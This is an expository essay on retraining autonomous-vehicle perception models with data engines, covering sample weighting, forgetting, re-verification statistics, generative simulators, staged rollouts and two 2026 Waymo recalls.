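Suppose that one in 100 patches of foliage with a certain look hides a stop sign. A well-trained detector should give such a patch a confidence of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. If engineers count every sign example 20 times in training, the detector learns odds of 20 to 99, a confidence of 17 percent. If they count each one 100 times, the odds become 100 to 99, a confidence of just over 50 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the car now brakes for every such patch, and 99 times out of 100 there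 is no sign. The engineers can undo this by raising the threshold to match the weight, if they recorded the weight. Better images help more, because they contain details that distinguish patches that hide a sign from those that don't.

The problem is worst when there are few good labels. The supplement to *AIDE* (2024), an automatic data engine described below, tests adding 10, 20 and 30 human-labelled images to a large pool of automatically labelled ones, and warns against sampling both kinds at the same rate. With 30 human-labelled images in a pool of 30,000, a human-labelled one would come up about once in 1,000 draws. Raising their share to a tenth would show the model each of the 30 more than 100 times per pass, and it could memorise them.

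Repeating hard images can still work well when there are many of them. In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) started with 100,000 of NVIDIA's labelled road images and, in each of three rounds, added the 200,000 that an ensemble of detectors disagreed about most. One version could reselect images already in the training set, so its final 700,000 images included only 402,000 different ones.

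The detector trained on these scored 73.2, against 69.0 for one trained once on the whole set of about 850,000. The score for bicycles rose from 55.6 to 65.3, and the extra weight lowered the score for cars, the common class, only from 92.3 to 91.9. Without repeats, the advantage over random selection had almost disappeared by the third round (69.5 against 69.2), because most of the images had been selected by then.

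A developer can also set the weights from measured failures. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrain driving models on simulated scenes in which pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles. They group the scenes by how many seconds the car has before a collision. Each group's share of new training scenes is its failure rate in the last round divided by the sum of all the groups' rates, with a small minimum so that every group gets some. With failure rates of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent and 400 new scenes, the groups get 160, 120, 80 and 40.

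Xu and colleagues propose scoring each scene as V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s) + w₃D(s), where R is how dangerous the scene is, U is how uncertain the current model is about it, and D is how far it lies from the existing training data. U and D change with every retraining, so a scene's value changes too, and weights that suited one version of the model may be wrong for the next. Only R measures danger directly, so if U and D dominate the score, most of the labelling budget could go to objects that confuse the model but pose little danger, such as those on the far pavement.

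### Starting again or fine-tuning

In full retraining, the model starts from random or general-purpose parameter values and learns from all the data, old and new. Fine-tuning continues from the current model and needs far less computing, but it can cause forgetting, in which the model gets worse at whatever the new data leaves out.

In an extreme case from *AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024), a detector learned new classes of object from automatically labelled images. It scored 26.6 AP on the familiar classes when those classes were also labelled automatically in the new images, and 1.58 when they were not. A likely reason is that anything without a label counts as background during training, so each unlabelled car in the new images trained the detector to ignore cars. A team that collects clips of half-hidden stop signs and labels only the signs would make the same mistake.

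Developers have settled on different compromises:

- Haussmann and colleagues trained a new model from scratch in each round.
- *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, goes back to the originally shipped model in each round and trains it on everything collected so far.
- Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026) continues from the latest model, training on new corrections plus a sample of old data. The sample leaves out any labels that the corrections replaced, so the model doesn't relearn the mistake.
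- Zhu and colleagues retrain on one batch of recent driving after another. They don't report how the result does on the images it first learned from.

If each round of retraining starts from the shipped model, engineers can undo the damage from a bad batch of labels by removing the batch and retraining, whereas the damage can persist in a chain of fine-tuned models. Either way, the developer needs to know which data went into each version. Xu and colleagues recommend tracking this with version trees. One drawback of full retraining is that two runs can have the same average score but fail on different images.

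Fine-tuning can also make later skills harder to learn. Luo and colleagues taught two driving models to stop at stop signs, and the models stopped before the line in 89.7 and 66.7 percent of test scenes. When the models had already been trained on hidden pedestrians, the figures were 59.9 and 35.8 percent. These models largely kept the pedestrian skill.

Even a small loss on common cases can outweigh a large gain on rare ones. Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs, of which 5,000 are half hidden. The old model misses 20 percent of the hidden signs and 0.1 percent of the plain ones, or 1,995 in all. The retrained model misses 5 percent of the hidden signs and 0.2 percent of the plain ones, or 2,240 in all. The fleet now misses 12 percent more signs, even though the model has improved greatly on the signs the team worked on. The drop in the detection rate on plain signs, from 99.9 to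 99.8 percent, could be mistaken for noise.

Luo and colleagues decide in advance to accept a retrained model only if its error on ordinary driving is at most 10 percent above the original model's. If they instead allowed 10 percent above the previous version's error, the error could rise to 61 percent above the original's after five rounds.

### What choosing the data does for detection

Haussmann and colleagues at NVIDIA also ran one of the few direct comparisons between automatic selection and selection by human experts. Their detector had seen few people and bicycles in the dark, so they began with a pool of 2 million night-time images. Eight detectors scored the images, and the team took the 19,000 with the most promising scores for people and bicycles. Experts chose another 19,000 by hand. The team labelled both sets, at nearly equal cost, and added each separately to the original training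 data.

On a test set drawn from both selections, the automatic choice raised the bicycle score by 5.94 points and the person score by 3.28, compared with 1.36 and 0.74 for the experts' choice. But that test set favours the model trained on the algorithm's picks, because it includes similar images. On test images from the experts' selection alone, the automatic choice gained 3.18 points for bicycles and 1.35 for people, against 2.28 and 1.28 for the experts' choice, and the experts' data did better for cars. Overall, the algorithm probably did at least as well as the experts and saved them the work. Nobody tested 19,000 night images picked at random, so it is unclear how much either method improved on simply labelling more night driving.

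The original test set showed no real difference between the old and new models. It had too little of what the team had fixed.

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo studied which objects people should label. They distinguished rare objects, which a model gets wrong because it has trained on too few examples, from hard ones, which stay ambiguous however many examples it trains on, such as a distant car that returns only a few lidar points. A separate model estimated how common each detected object's features were, and people labelled the 1,268 rarest tracks, about 3 percent of those available. The offline model labelled the rest.

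This raised the score on large vehicles by 31 percent, from 43.6 to 57.1. Doubling the human share to 6 percent produced a detector that matched one trained entirely on human labels. Picking the tracks that the detector got most wrong did not help, even when the true labels were used to find them, because it mostly selected hard cases. Error-based triggers may have the same problem, since they also select by mistakes.

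The distinction can exclude objects that the planner needs, though. One of the Waymo filters drops any object more than 50 metres away or with fewer than 200 lidar points. More data may well do little for AP on such objects, but to stop gently from 50 km/h, a car needs to detect a sign at about 48 metres, and from higher speeds well beyond 50. The method also scores only objects that the detector has already found, so, like a trigger classifier, it can't pick out the ones the detector missed.

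AIDE tried to automate the whole loop. A model that handles both images and text describes a scene, and software compares the description with the list of classes that the detector knows. If something is new, the system finds similar images, labels them automatically and retrains the detector. A language model then suggests varied scenes for testing the retrained detector, and people correct the mistakes. On new classes it reached 12.0 AP, against 9.7 for the baseline. That is still a very low score, and a planner couldn't rely on such a detector. The result is better evidence that the system can find new kinds of object automatically than that it can detect them reliably.

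The open-source *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to fisheye cameras above road junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The team ran five off-the-shelf models to detect pedestrians and cyclists, and kept frames where at least three agreed. These models had found only 25 to 44 percent of the people in the team's own labelled images, so the team used them only to choose frames and labelled 100 of those by hand.

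At one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, adding the 100 frames raised AP by 17 percent in relative terms and lowered recall by 2 percent. The checkpoint with the best recall had 26 percent more recall, but 39 percent less precision and 10 percent less AP. A single round of the loop could therefore look like progress or a setback depending on which checkpoint the team released. Bogdoll and colleagues prefer one that balances AP with precision and recall, with 13 percent more recall and 6 percent less precision. They appear to have chosen checkpoints on the same validation images they used to report results, which makes each choice look somewhat better than it would on new images.

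AdaptAV, from August 2026, removes human labelling. A car uploads compressed video, a large model in the cloud labels it, and the car's small model is retrained on those labels and sent back. Both models had previously trained only on Waymo's images. On another dataset, BDD100K, the small model's score for cars was 0.6, and retraining raised it to nearly 60. Almost any retraining would look good from such a low starting score, so the gain is stronger evidence that a small detector transfers badly to new footage than that continuous updates are valuable.

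Zhu and colleagues also found that keeping frames where an object appeared or disappeared worked better than keeping one frame in every few, since a waiting car records the same scene many times. They then ran the loop on a small autonomous shuttle. Their evidence of improvement is that the small model's error fell when measured against the large cloud model's labels, which shows that the small model came to agree with the large one. But the large model scored only 45 for people even on footage like its own training data, and the shuttle trial had no way to detect a pedestrian that both models missed.

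These five experiments are good evidence that well-chosen labels improve a detector on the objects the engineers were looking for, often with a few percent of the labelling effort. But they all measured success by detection scores, and none connected the detector to a planner. AP counts a pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one in the car's lane, and an isolated error the same as one of ten in consecutive frames, so a higher score doesn't show that perception meets its contract more often where it matters.

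### What retraining does to driving

The newest work does measure driving, but it trains models that turn images directly into a path for the car, so it can't isolate the effect of better perception. In the most careful experiment, Luo and colleagues built photorealistic copies of recorded streets, inserted a parked vehicle, and had a pedestrian step out from behind it 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision. They paired each scene with one that had the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. They added 500 new pairs to the training data in the first round and 400 in each of the next four, mixed with ordinary driving.

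The first tests were open loop and checked whether each planned path would hit the pedestrian. On 200 scenes not used for training or selection, the share without a collision rose from 26.1 to 57.9 percent for the AutoVLA model and from 39.0 to 76.5 percent for ReCogDrive. In the twin scenes, the models braked unnecessarily at most 1.3 percent of the time.

The twins were essential because without them in the training data, the model learned to brake everywhere. That gave it a much higher collision-free share, 94.4 percent, so a data engine that collects only dangerous clips and tests models only on danger would select it.

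Even with the twins, retraining only partly worked. The models slowed down before reaching the parked vehicle, but braked little more once the pedestrian appeared. Retraining did not change the image-processing part of either model, and in ReCogDrive it changed only the planner. So the clearest driving gains in this literature came from driving more cautiously with the same perception.

The most worrying results come from closed-loop simulation, where the open-loop retraining raised AutoVLA's rate of pedestrian collisions from 35.6 to 74.9 percent, even though its open-loop score had more than doubled. One plausible reason is that the training images came from the viewpoint of an expert driver who had already slowed down. A model that slows slightly less soon reaches positions that the expert never did, and makes further mistakes there. Luo and colleagues report closed-loop improvements as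 well, so retraining need not make closed-loop driving worse, but a team that tested only on recordings would have released this model as an improvement.

On a real car, ReCogDrive passed the hidden pedestrian safely in 4 of 5 runs after retraining, compared with 1 of 5 before. If retraining had no effect, an improvement at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

*Lao Siji* avoids the expert's viewpoint by letting the model drive in simulation and training it on the situations it reaches, up to its first serious mistake. It ran five such rounds, the first in 1,031 scenes and the rest in 719 others. This addresses the shift directly, because each round contains positions that the previous version of the model reached. However, version six is still trained on situations that versions one to five reached.

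When Xiaomi's loop confirms a failure, it corrects the labelling system as well as the driving model, which is sensible because the labeller would otherwise repeat its errors. *DriveFoundry* reports that its model had fewer close encounters and road departures in simulation than a model almost four times its size, but made less progress along the route. It also reports real-vehicle tests in which the software ran fast enough. These headline results compare the model with others, so they don't show how much one pass through the loop contributed.

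A more direct experiment would test the old and retrained perception models with the same planner on the same simulated roads. Miao and colleagues' simulation of cars following a lead vehicle, which includes three controllers and six kinds of weather, would be enough for a first attempt. The engineers would count contract violations by distance and speed, along with hard braking and collisions, then repeat the runs with a second planner to see whether any gain depends on the first.

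## Checking the contract again after retraining

A retrained model can score better overall and still do worse in a situation where the planner relies on it. Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 stationary vehicles, 99,000 of them on dry roads and 1,000 on wet roads at dusk. The old perception model violates its contract on 198 of the dry ones and 1 of the wet ones. The retrained model violates it on 99 and 20. Total violations fall by 40 percent, from 199 to 119, but the rate on wet roads at dusk rises from 0.1 to 2 percent. If the developer set the car's wet-weather speed based on the old model's reliability there, that speed is no longer justified.

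*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) distinguishes a change in which states a system visits from a change in what perception outputs in a given state. New perception weights change the outputs and usually the states too, because the planner acts on the new estimates. A planner update changes only the states. After either kind of update, the old conformance figure no longer measures the current system. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) limit their reliability results to the period between significant software updates, and count further training or a changed decision threshold as significant.

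A change in how a car drives can break a guarantee even without retraining. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for errors in a model of a system's motion, which are closely related to perception errors. In the paper's example, a quantity x must stay above zero. It always does under the controller that collects the data, and the errors from those runs are used to set a safety margin for a new controller. The new controller pushes the system in a direction that the old one never did. When it does so at the boundary, the model's error is at least twice the margin, and x falls below zero.

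Other road users add to the shift because they react to a changed controller, as *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out. For example, a pedestrian may step out in front of a car that slows early but wait for one that doesn't.

Some evidence from the old version may still count if engineers have good grounds to believe that the new version is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much, using miles driven without a fatality. In one example, the old version needs 69 million such miles to support a safety claim. If the assessor is 80 percent sure that the new version is safer, the new version still needs 170 million of its own after the old one has driven its 69 million. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, in some cases the new version needs none.

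*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before a change replace only about 120 after it. In that example only the season changed and the software stayed the same; the paper leaves software updates to future work. In both papers, the value of the old evidence depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. A higher average score is weak support for that when the contract has to hold in each condition.

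### The steps in order

The developer therefore has to measure conformance again:

1. List the contracts that the changed module serves or depends on. A pedestrian detector serves the distance limit that the planner uses for braking, and probably also the prediction software, which needs steady detections to estimate where someone is heading. It depends on the timing of the camera images. If several detectors share layers, retraining those layers for stop signs changes all of them, so every contract they serve goes on the list.
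2. Rerun the stored failure cases. Waymo does something similar with simulated near-collisions. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), it runs each candidate release on a set of scenarios for the intended operating conditions, some carried over from earlier releases and some new. A failure at this step is a good reason to stop. A pass is weak evidence, because engineers may have trained the model on these very cases.
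3. Sample fresh cases from the states that the new software reaches. Engineers start a closed-loop simulator at randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving and let the new perception and planner drive. They then compare each estimate with the simulator's own record of where everything is, which few cars on the road could supply.
4. Estimate the violation rate separately for each condition, such as weather, speed and type of road.
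5. If the results lead engineers to change the planner, go back to step 3. Suppose they respond to the wet-road figure by making the car brake earlier. The car then has to detect stationary vehicles from farther away, where nobody has measured the new model.

Step 4 matters because failures cluster. In the car-following simulations by Miao and colleagues, 7 of the 12 failures that their correction could not prevent happened on the left-hand curve, and none happened in the lightest of the five fog and rain settings. Their overall conformance figure shows neither pattern.

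Failure rates by condition are also easier to reuse where the mix of driving conditions differs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives the overall failure rate as θ = Σ θᵢOpᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and Opᵢ is the share of driving done in that condition. For the retrained model above, this gives 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.119 percent. In a rainier city where a tenth of the encounters are on wet roads at dusk, the same model's rate would be 0.29 percent.

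Step 5 could in principle repeat forever, since each new planner needs a new measurement and each measurement may call for a new planner. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by limiting the size of each change. Before updating the controller, they calculate how much the update could increase the error and add that amount to the margin. After the update, they collect new data and recalculate. The probabilistic guarantee then holds in every round. The method requires knowing how quickly the error can change as the system's path changes, which is very hard to establish for a neural network that processes street scenes. But a developer can still follow the general idea by changing the planner in small steps and adding margin before each one.

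### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose perception violates its contract in a fraction p of encounters, and the encounters are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A test with no violations in n encounters therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters. The general formula that Li and colleagues use to estimate conformance, n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the margin and 1 − δ the confidence, is a poor choice here. It works for any measured share, but at the same confidence it requires 150 million encounters for a margin of 1 in 10,000.

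One violation in the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300. If engineers repair the fault by retraining, the count restarts at zero because the model has new weights.

Good models can also fail this test. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, will show at least one violation in 30,000 encounters about a quarter of the time. Engineers can reduce this risk by planning a longer test of about 47,000 encounters that tolerates one violation, which the same model would fail about 8 percent of the time. They have to choose the longer test beforehand, since extending a test only after a bad result makes the bound too optimistic.

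The log should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who know whether a failure was a missed hazard or a false alarm with assessors who know only that something failed. In one of their calculations, an assessor who takes the kind of failure into account needs about a thousand times more failure-free decisions to regain confidence after a single failure, so leaving this detail out of the log can make the assessment more optimistic.

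All 30,000 encounters have to be of the kind the claim covers. If the planner relies on the contract in each combination of six kinds of weather and three speed ranges, the 18 combinations need 540,000 encounters. Rare conditions need fewer when only the overall rate matters. If a condition makes up 1 percent of encounters, 300 clean ones are enough to show that its own rate is below 1 percent, so it adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate.

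For the braking contract, an encounter should be one whole approach to an obstacle, because frames from the same approach show the same object in the same light. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames might come from only 1,000 three-second approaches, which would support a bound of about 1 in 330.

### Near-duplicates and reused tests

Different approaches can also be near-duplicates. Suppose the 30,000 clips come from 300 junctions, with 100 clips from each. If a junction's layout and lighting almost entirely determine whether perception works there, the developer has in effect run only 300 tests, and the bound is 1 in 100. If clips from the same junction are only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 independent clips and a bound of roughly 1 in 900. A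 simulator makes this worse, because it can easily produce a thousand versions of one scene with different car colours.

Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence in a safety claim that the evidence allows, for an assessor who accepts that successes may come in runs. As the number of failure-free decisions grew, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because an unreliable system that had stayed in easy conditions for a long time would also produce a very long failure-free run. Sampling many places, days and kinds of weather helps more than extending the run.

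Test cases that engineers have trained on are worse than duplicates, because the 3/n rule applies only to test cases drawn after training has finished. Engineers can easily make this mistake with a data engine, since the natural response to a failed test case is to collect similar clips and train on them. Once they do, the failed case belongs with the stored failures, and the test set needs a new case to replace it.

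Reusing a test set can weaken the bound even if no test clip enters the training data. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate models on the same 30,000 encounters and releases one that has no violations. If every candidate has a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent, the team can require 99.75 percent confidence for each candidate, which doubles the test to about 60,000 encounters.

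Sharing a simulator between training and testing causes a similar problem. Waymo uses its simulator both to train the Driver by reinforcement learning and to test it. If the simulated pedestrians always stop at the kerb when a car approaches, the Driver can learn to rely on that, and new scenarios from the same simulator won't expose the mistake. Finding it requires a comparison with something outside the simulator.

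### Waymo's generative simulator

Waymo introduced such a simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It generates sensor data with a trained model, so engineers don't have to build the scene by hand or replay a recording. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

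Engineers can control the simulation by changing the car's driving actions, by changing the layout of roads, signals and other road users, or by using text prompts to change the weather or time of day. They can start from a recorded drive and continue along a route the car never took. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo would have sensed in the same place. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

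This is very useful for step 3 because, if the new software brakes later than the old one, the simulator can generate the view from the closer position. Waymo says that reconstructions of recorded scenes break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the real one, while its model stays realistic. But when a reconstruction breaks down, engineers can at least see that they have run out of data, whereas a generated scene may look just as convincing when it is wrong. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that a perfect-looking video can be physically impossible, and that a model with good open-loop scores can drift badly in a closed loop.

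For a perception contract, the most important comparison is between the model's errors on real sensor data and its errors on simulated data. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, distinguishes between checking whether simulated conditions match physical measurements and checking whether the system behaves the same way in simulated and real conditions. A developer could drive a car with accurate reference sensors towards a parked van in real fog, recreate the approach in the simulator, and run the same perception model on both. If the model overestimates the distance by 12 percent in reality but 4 percent in simulation, tests in the simulator will pass models that break a contract allowing at most 10 percent error.

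The simulated world must also respond correctly to what the car does. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, explain why this is hard for generative models. They learn mostly from recordings of how people actually drive, so they have seen few examples of the unusual actions that a new planner might take. The researchers propose five levels of evidence:

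- The generated scenes look realistic.
- Different driving actions lead to different results.
- The developer states the conditions and length of simulation for which the responses match reality, and the simulator refuses to run outside them.
- Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
- Results in simulation predict results on the road.

Of the two driving models tested on the lower levels, Vista and Epona, the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are enough to show that checking visual quality can't replace the other checks.

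The simulated behaviour of other road users needs its own comparison with recorded traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a public benchmark, defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. A simulator with only average drivers would not meet that definition, and a release test needs inattentive drivers too. Recorded traffic shows how people reacted to the cars that were there, so it is a weaker guide to how they would react to a new planner.

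Finally, the developer can compare how often things go wrong in simulation and in real driving. Zhao and colleagues work through an illustrative case with 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). They require 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, and the data give only 83 percent. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, just passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find a rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent. That narrow range applies only to the simulator, because with 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, the real rate could be from about 2 to 5 percent.

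This comparison can't work directly for violations as rare as 1 in 10,000, because 500 real scenarios would contain none 95 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with rare failures. It is more practical to compare something that every drive produces, such as the size of the distance error at 30 metres. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real drives with simulated versions of them to estimate averages, such as the average closest distance to another vehicle. This way, 138 real drives through intersections gave as precise an estimate as 807 would have given alone. All of those drives used the same driving policy, so after an update a developer would have to check that real and simulated results still agree as closely.

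Published studies rarely make all of these comparisons. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests. Only 61 measured more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and measuring several still doesn't show which mismatch changes a test's result. Waymo's announcement gives no realism measurements. The company may well have them, but outsiders can't yet judge how far to trust a pass in its simulator. Tornado simulations have hardly any real driving to be compared with, so they are better for finding faults than for estimating how often those faults occur.

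### The layer that checks each path

Even a good test only limits how often perception violates its contract, so some violations will happen on the road. Waymo has a last check in the car itself, a separate AI-based system. It compares every trajectory the Driver proposes with physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that would violate a limit or risk a collision. Salako and Muhammad describe the general design as a doer, a checker and a fallback. The checker can approve the doer's plan, reject it, or switch to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state.

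Such a layer is good at catching planning mistakes. For example, it can reject a path that goes through a pedestrian whom perception has detected. It can also make some perception errors harmless, since a cyclist mistaken for a motorcyclist is still an obstacle on the path. If perception misses a stop sign that is on Waymo's detailed map, a layer that reads the map can still require the car to stop, but this won't help with a temporary sign that isn't on the map.

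But the layer inherits any perception error that makes a dangerous path look safe. The car in the braking example travels at 15 m/s and needs 26.25 metres to stop. If perception places an obstacle at 24 metres and the planner proposes to carry on, the layer calculates that the car must brake at once. If the obstacle is really 26 metres away but perception reports 34, the layer calculates that there is room to spare and approves the path, as the planner did. If perception misses the obstacle entirely, the layer treats the road as empty.

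The layer could assume the shortest distance the contract permits, as the planner can, but errors larger than the contract allows would still get past it. To catch a missed obstacle, the layer needs information that doesn't come from the same perception model. For example, it could check whether raw lidar points show something solid on the proposed path. Waymo hasn't said whether its layer does this. Its December 2025 post says the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, which suggests the Driver and the layer share at least some inputs. If so, a retrained perception model could cause the same error in both.

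The layer also needs its own tests, both for dangerous paths it approves and for safe paths it blocks. Blocked paths are harder to judge because the car never drives them, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened, as Waymo did after its operators took over. Since the layer is itself a trained system, retraining it also makes its old test results out of date. It belongs on the list in step 1 whenever engineers retrain either the layer or the perception that feeds it.

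## Releasing the update and limiting where the cars may drive

Tests before release miss some faults, so a careful developer uses a staged rollout. The developer installs the new version on a small share of the fleet, compares those cars with the rest, and widens the release in steps.

Suppose a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis drives 4 million miles a week. The developer might update 40 cars, then 400, then 2,000, then all of them. It should pick the cars at random within each city so that the comparison between the old and new software is fair.

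Within hours, engineers can see whether the new model takes longer to process each image, which matters because a small camera delay was enough to break the quadcopter's contract. Over the next few days, they can compare how often the old and new versions brake hard, request remote help, and make distance estimates that conflict with the car's own data a second later. If the old version brakes hard once every 500 miles, 40 cars will do it about 80 times a week. A version that brakes hard 50% more often will do it about 120 times, which is far more than chance would explain.

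Rarer faults take longer to find. Suppose the new version makes a dangerous mistake once every 200,000 miles. Forty cars drive 40,000 miles a week, so they have an 18 percent chance of making it at least once in the first week. Four hundred cars drive 800,000 miles in two weeks and would make it about four times. To rule out a fault at this rate with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs about 600,000 miles without the mistake, which takes 15 weeks with 40 cars or a week and a half with 400. Injury crashes are too rare to help at this stage, since 40 cars would have one every eight or nine months at Waymo's published rate.

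Releasing an update in stages reduces the number of further bad events while engineers work out what caused the first. During a two-day investigation, the fleet would have nearly six more events on average if all 4,000 cars were on the new version, but only about half an event if 400 were. Staging doesn't reduce the number of events before the release stops. If a single event is enough to stop it, the fleet will have one on average however small the first stage is, because fewer cars take longer to have one.

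The developer should decide beforehand what will stop the release, and whether stopping means pausing further installations, putting the old version back, or keeping the cars off certain roads. Repeated checks of the accumulating data raise a comparison's false alarm rate, from 5 percent with one check to about 19 percent with ten. That is tolerable because a false alarm delays the release by a few days, whereas ending a stage early because the numbers look good is more dangerous.

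Restoring the old version isn't always safe either, because its known faults return. The cars also need the triggers that engineers trained for that version.

In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its FSD beta to drivers in an early-access programme, and within a day they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. In its recall report, Tesla blamed a communication fault between the computer's two chips, which made the vision networks run irregularly and estimate the speed of other vehicles wrongly. Tesla withdrew the version and sent out a corrected one about two days after the original release. The recall covered 11,704 cars, a small part of Tesla's fleet at the time. Replaying recordings through the new networks on an ordinary server would probably not have exposed this kind of fault.

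### Narrowing the conditions instead

If a model fails to meet its contract in some conditions, the developer can exclude those conditions from the contract instead of retraining the model. Li and colleagues did this with the worst lighting in their landing study. For a fleet, this means changing the conditions in which the cars may drive, for example by keeping them off certain roads.

A limit leaves the model's weights unchanged, so test results for the remaining conditions still mostly apply, though not perfectly, because the limit also changes the mix of driving. Suppose a fifth of a fleet's miles are on freeways and the rest are on streets, and perception violates its contract once per 100,000 miles on freeways and twice per 100,000 miles on streets. Banning freeways eliminates the freeway violations, which may be the more dangerous ones, but raises the fleet's average from 1.8 to 2.0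 violations per 100,000 miles.

The car or its operator must also be able to tell where the limit begins without relying on the perception that failed. For example, a car that can't recognise a closed lane can't follow a rule against driving in one. A rule against driving on freeways works because the map shows where they are, but it also rules out a lot of safe driving. Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show how quickly such limits can be imposed and what their drawbacks are.

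### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo defines the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, where the car could lose control. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and is based on this one event.

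So perception worked at least in part. The problem may be how the planner handled an uncertain estimate. Cameras and lidar can detect the water's surface but usually not its depth, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would risk being hit from behind. More pictures of floods might help less than a better rule for what to do when the depth is unknown.

On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. These limits should work even if the cars are poor at recognising water, provided that the weather data and the list of risky roads are good. Waymo said in a statement quoted by TTNews that it was developing further software safeguards.

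Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, and the company reported it on 1 May. Ten days later, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it had not supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report. No final remedy seems to have appeared by early December, more than seven months after the event, and the weather and map limits are still the only published fix.

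### Closed freeway lanes

The second recall came after Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo doesn't say how many cars made each, so outsiders can't tell how much a better detector would have helped.

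The April list of planned closures helps cars avoid ramps that the road agency has announced it will close, but it helps less with failures like those in May, when a car already on an open freeway drives through a gap in the cones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, lists the freeway restriction as the interim measure. Unlike the flood recall, this one did get a final remedy, which Waymo reported in an amended filing on 2 July:

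- The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards.
- It slows the car when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and in that situation it also responds better to emergency vehicles.
- Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered a zone.

The second item works only if the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and some of the cars may have failed to do that in May. The measures for planned closures don't depend on this detection.

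Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, before every car had it. It may have let only updated cars back on, but the filing doesn't specify. Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) did not report the return of the freeway service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles until 30 July. Waymo may have driven on freeways without paying passengers for some weeks in between, which would explain the gap and would have been a sensible extra stage.

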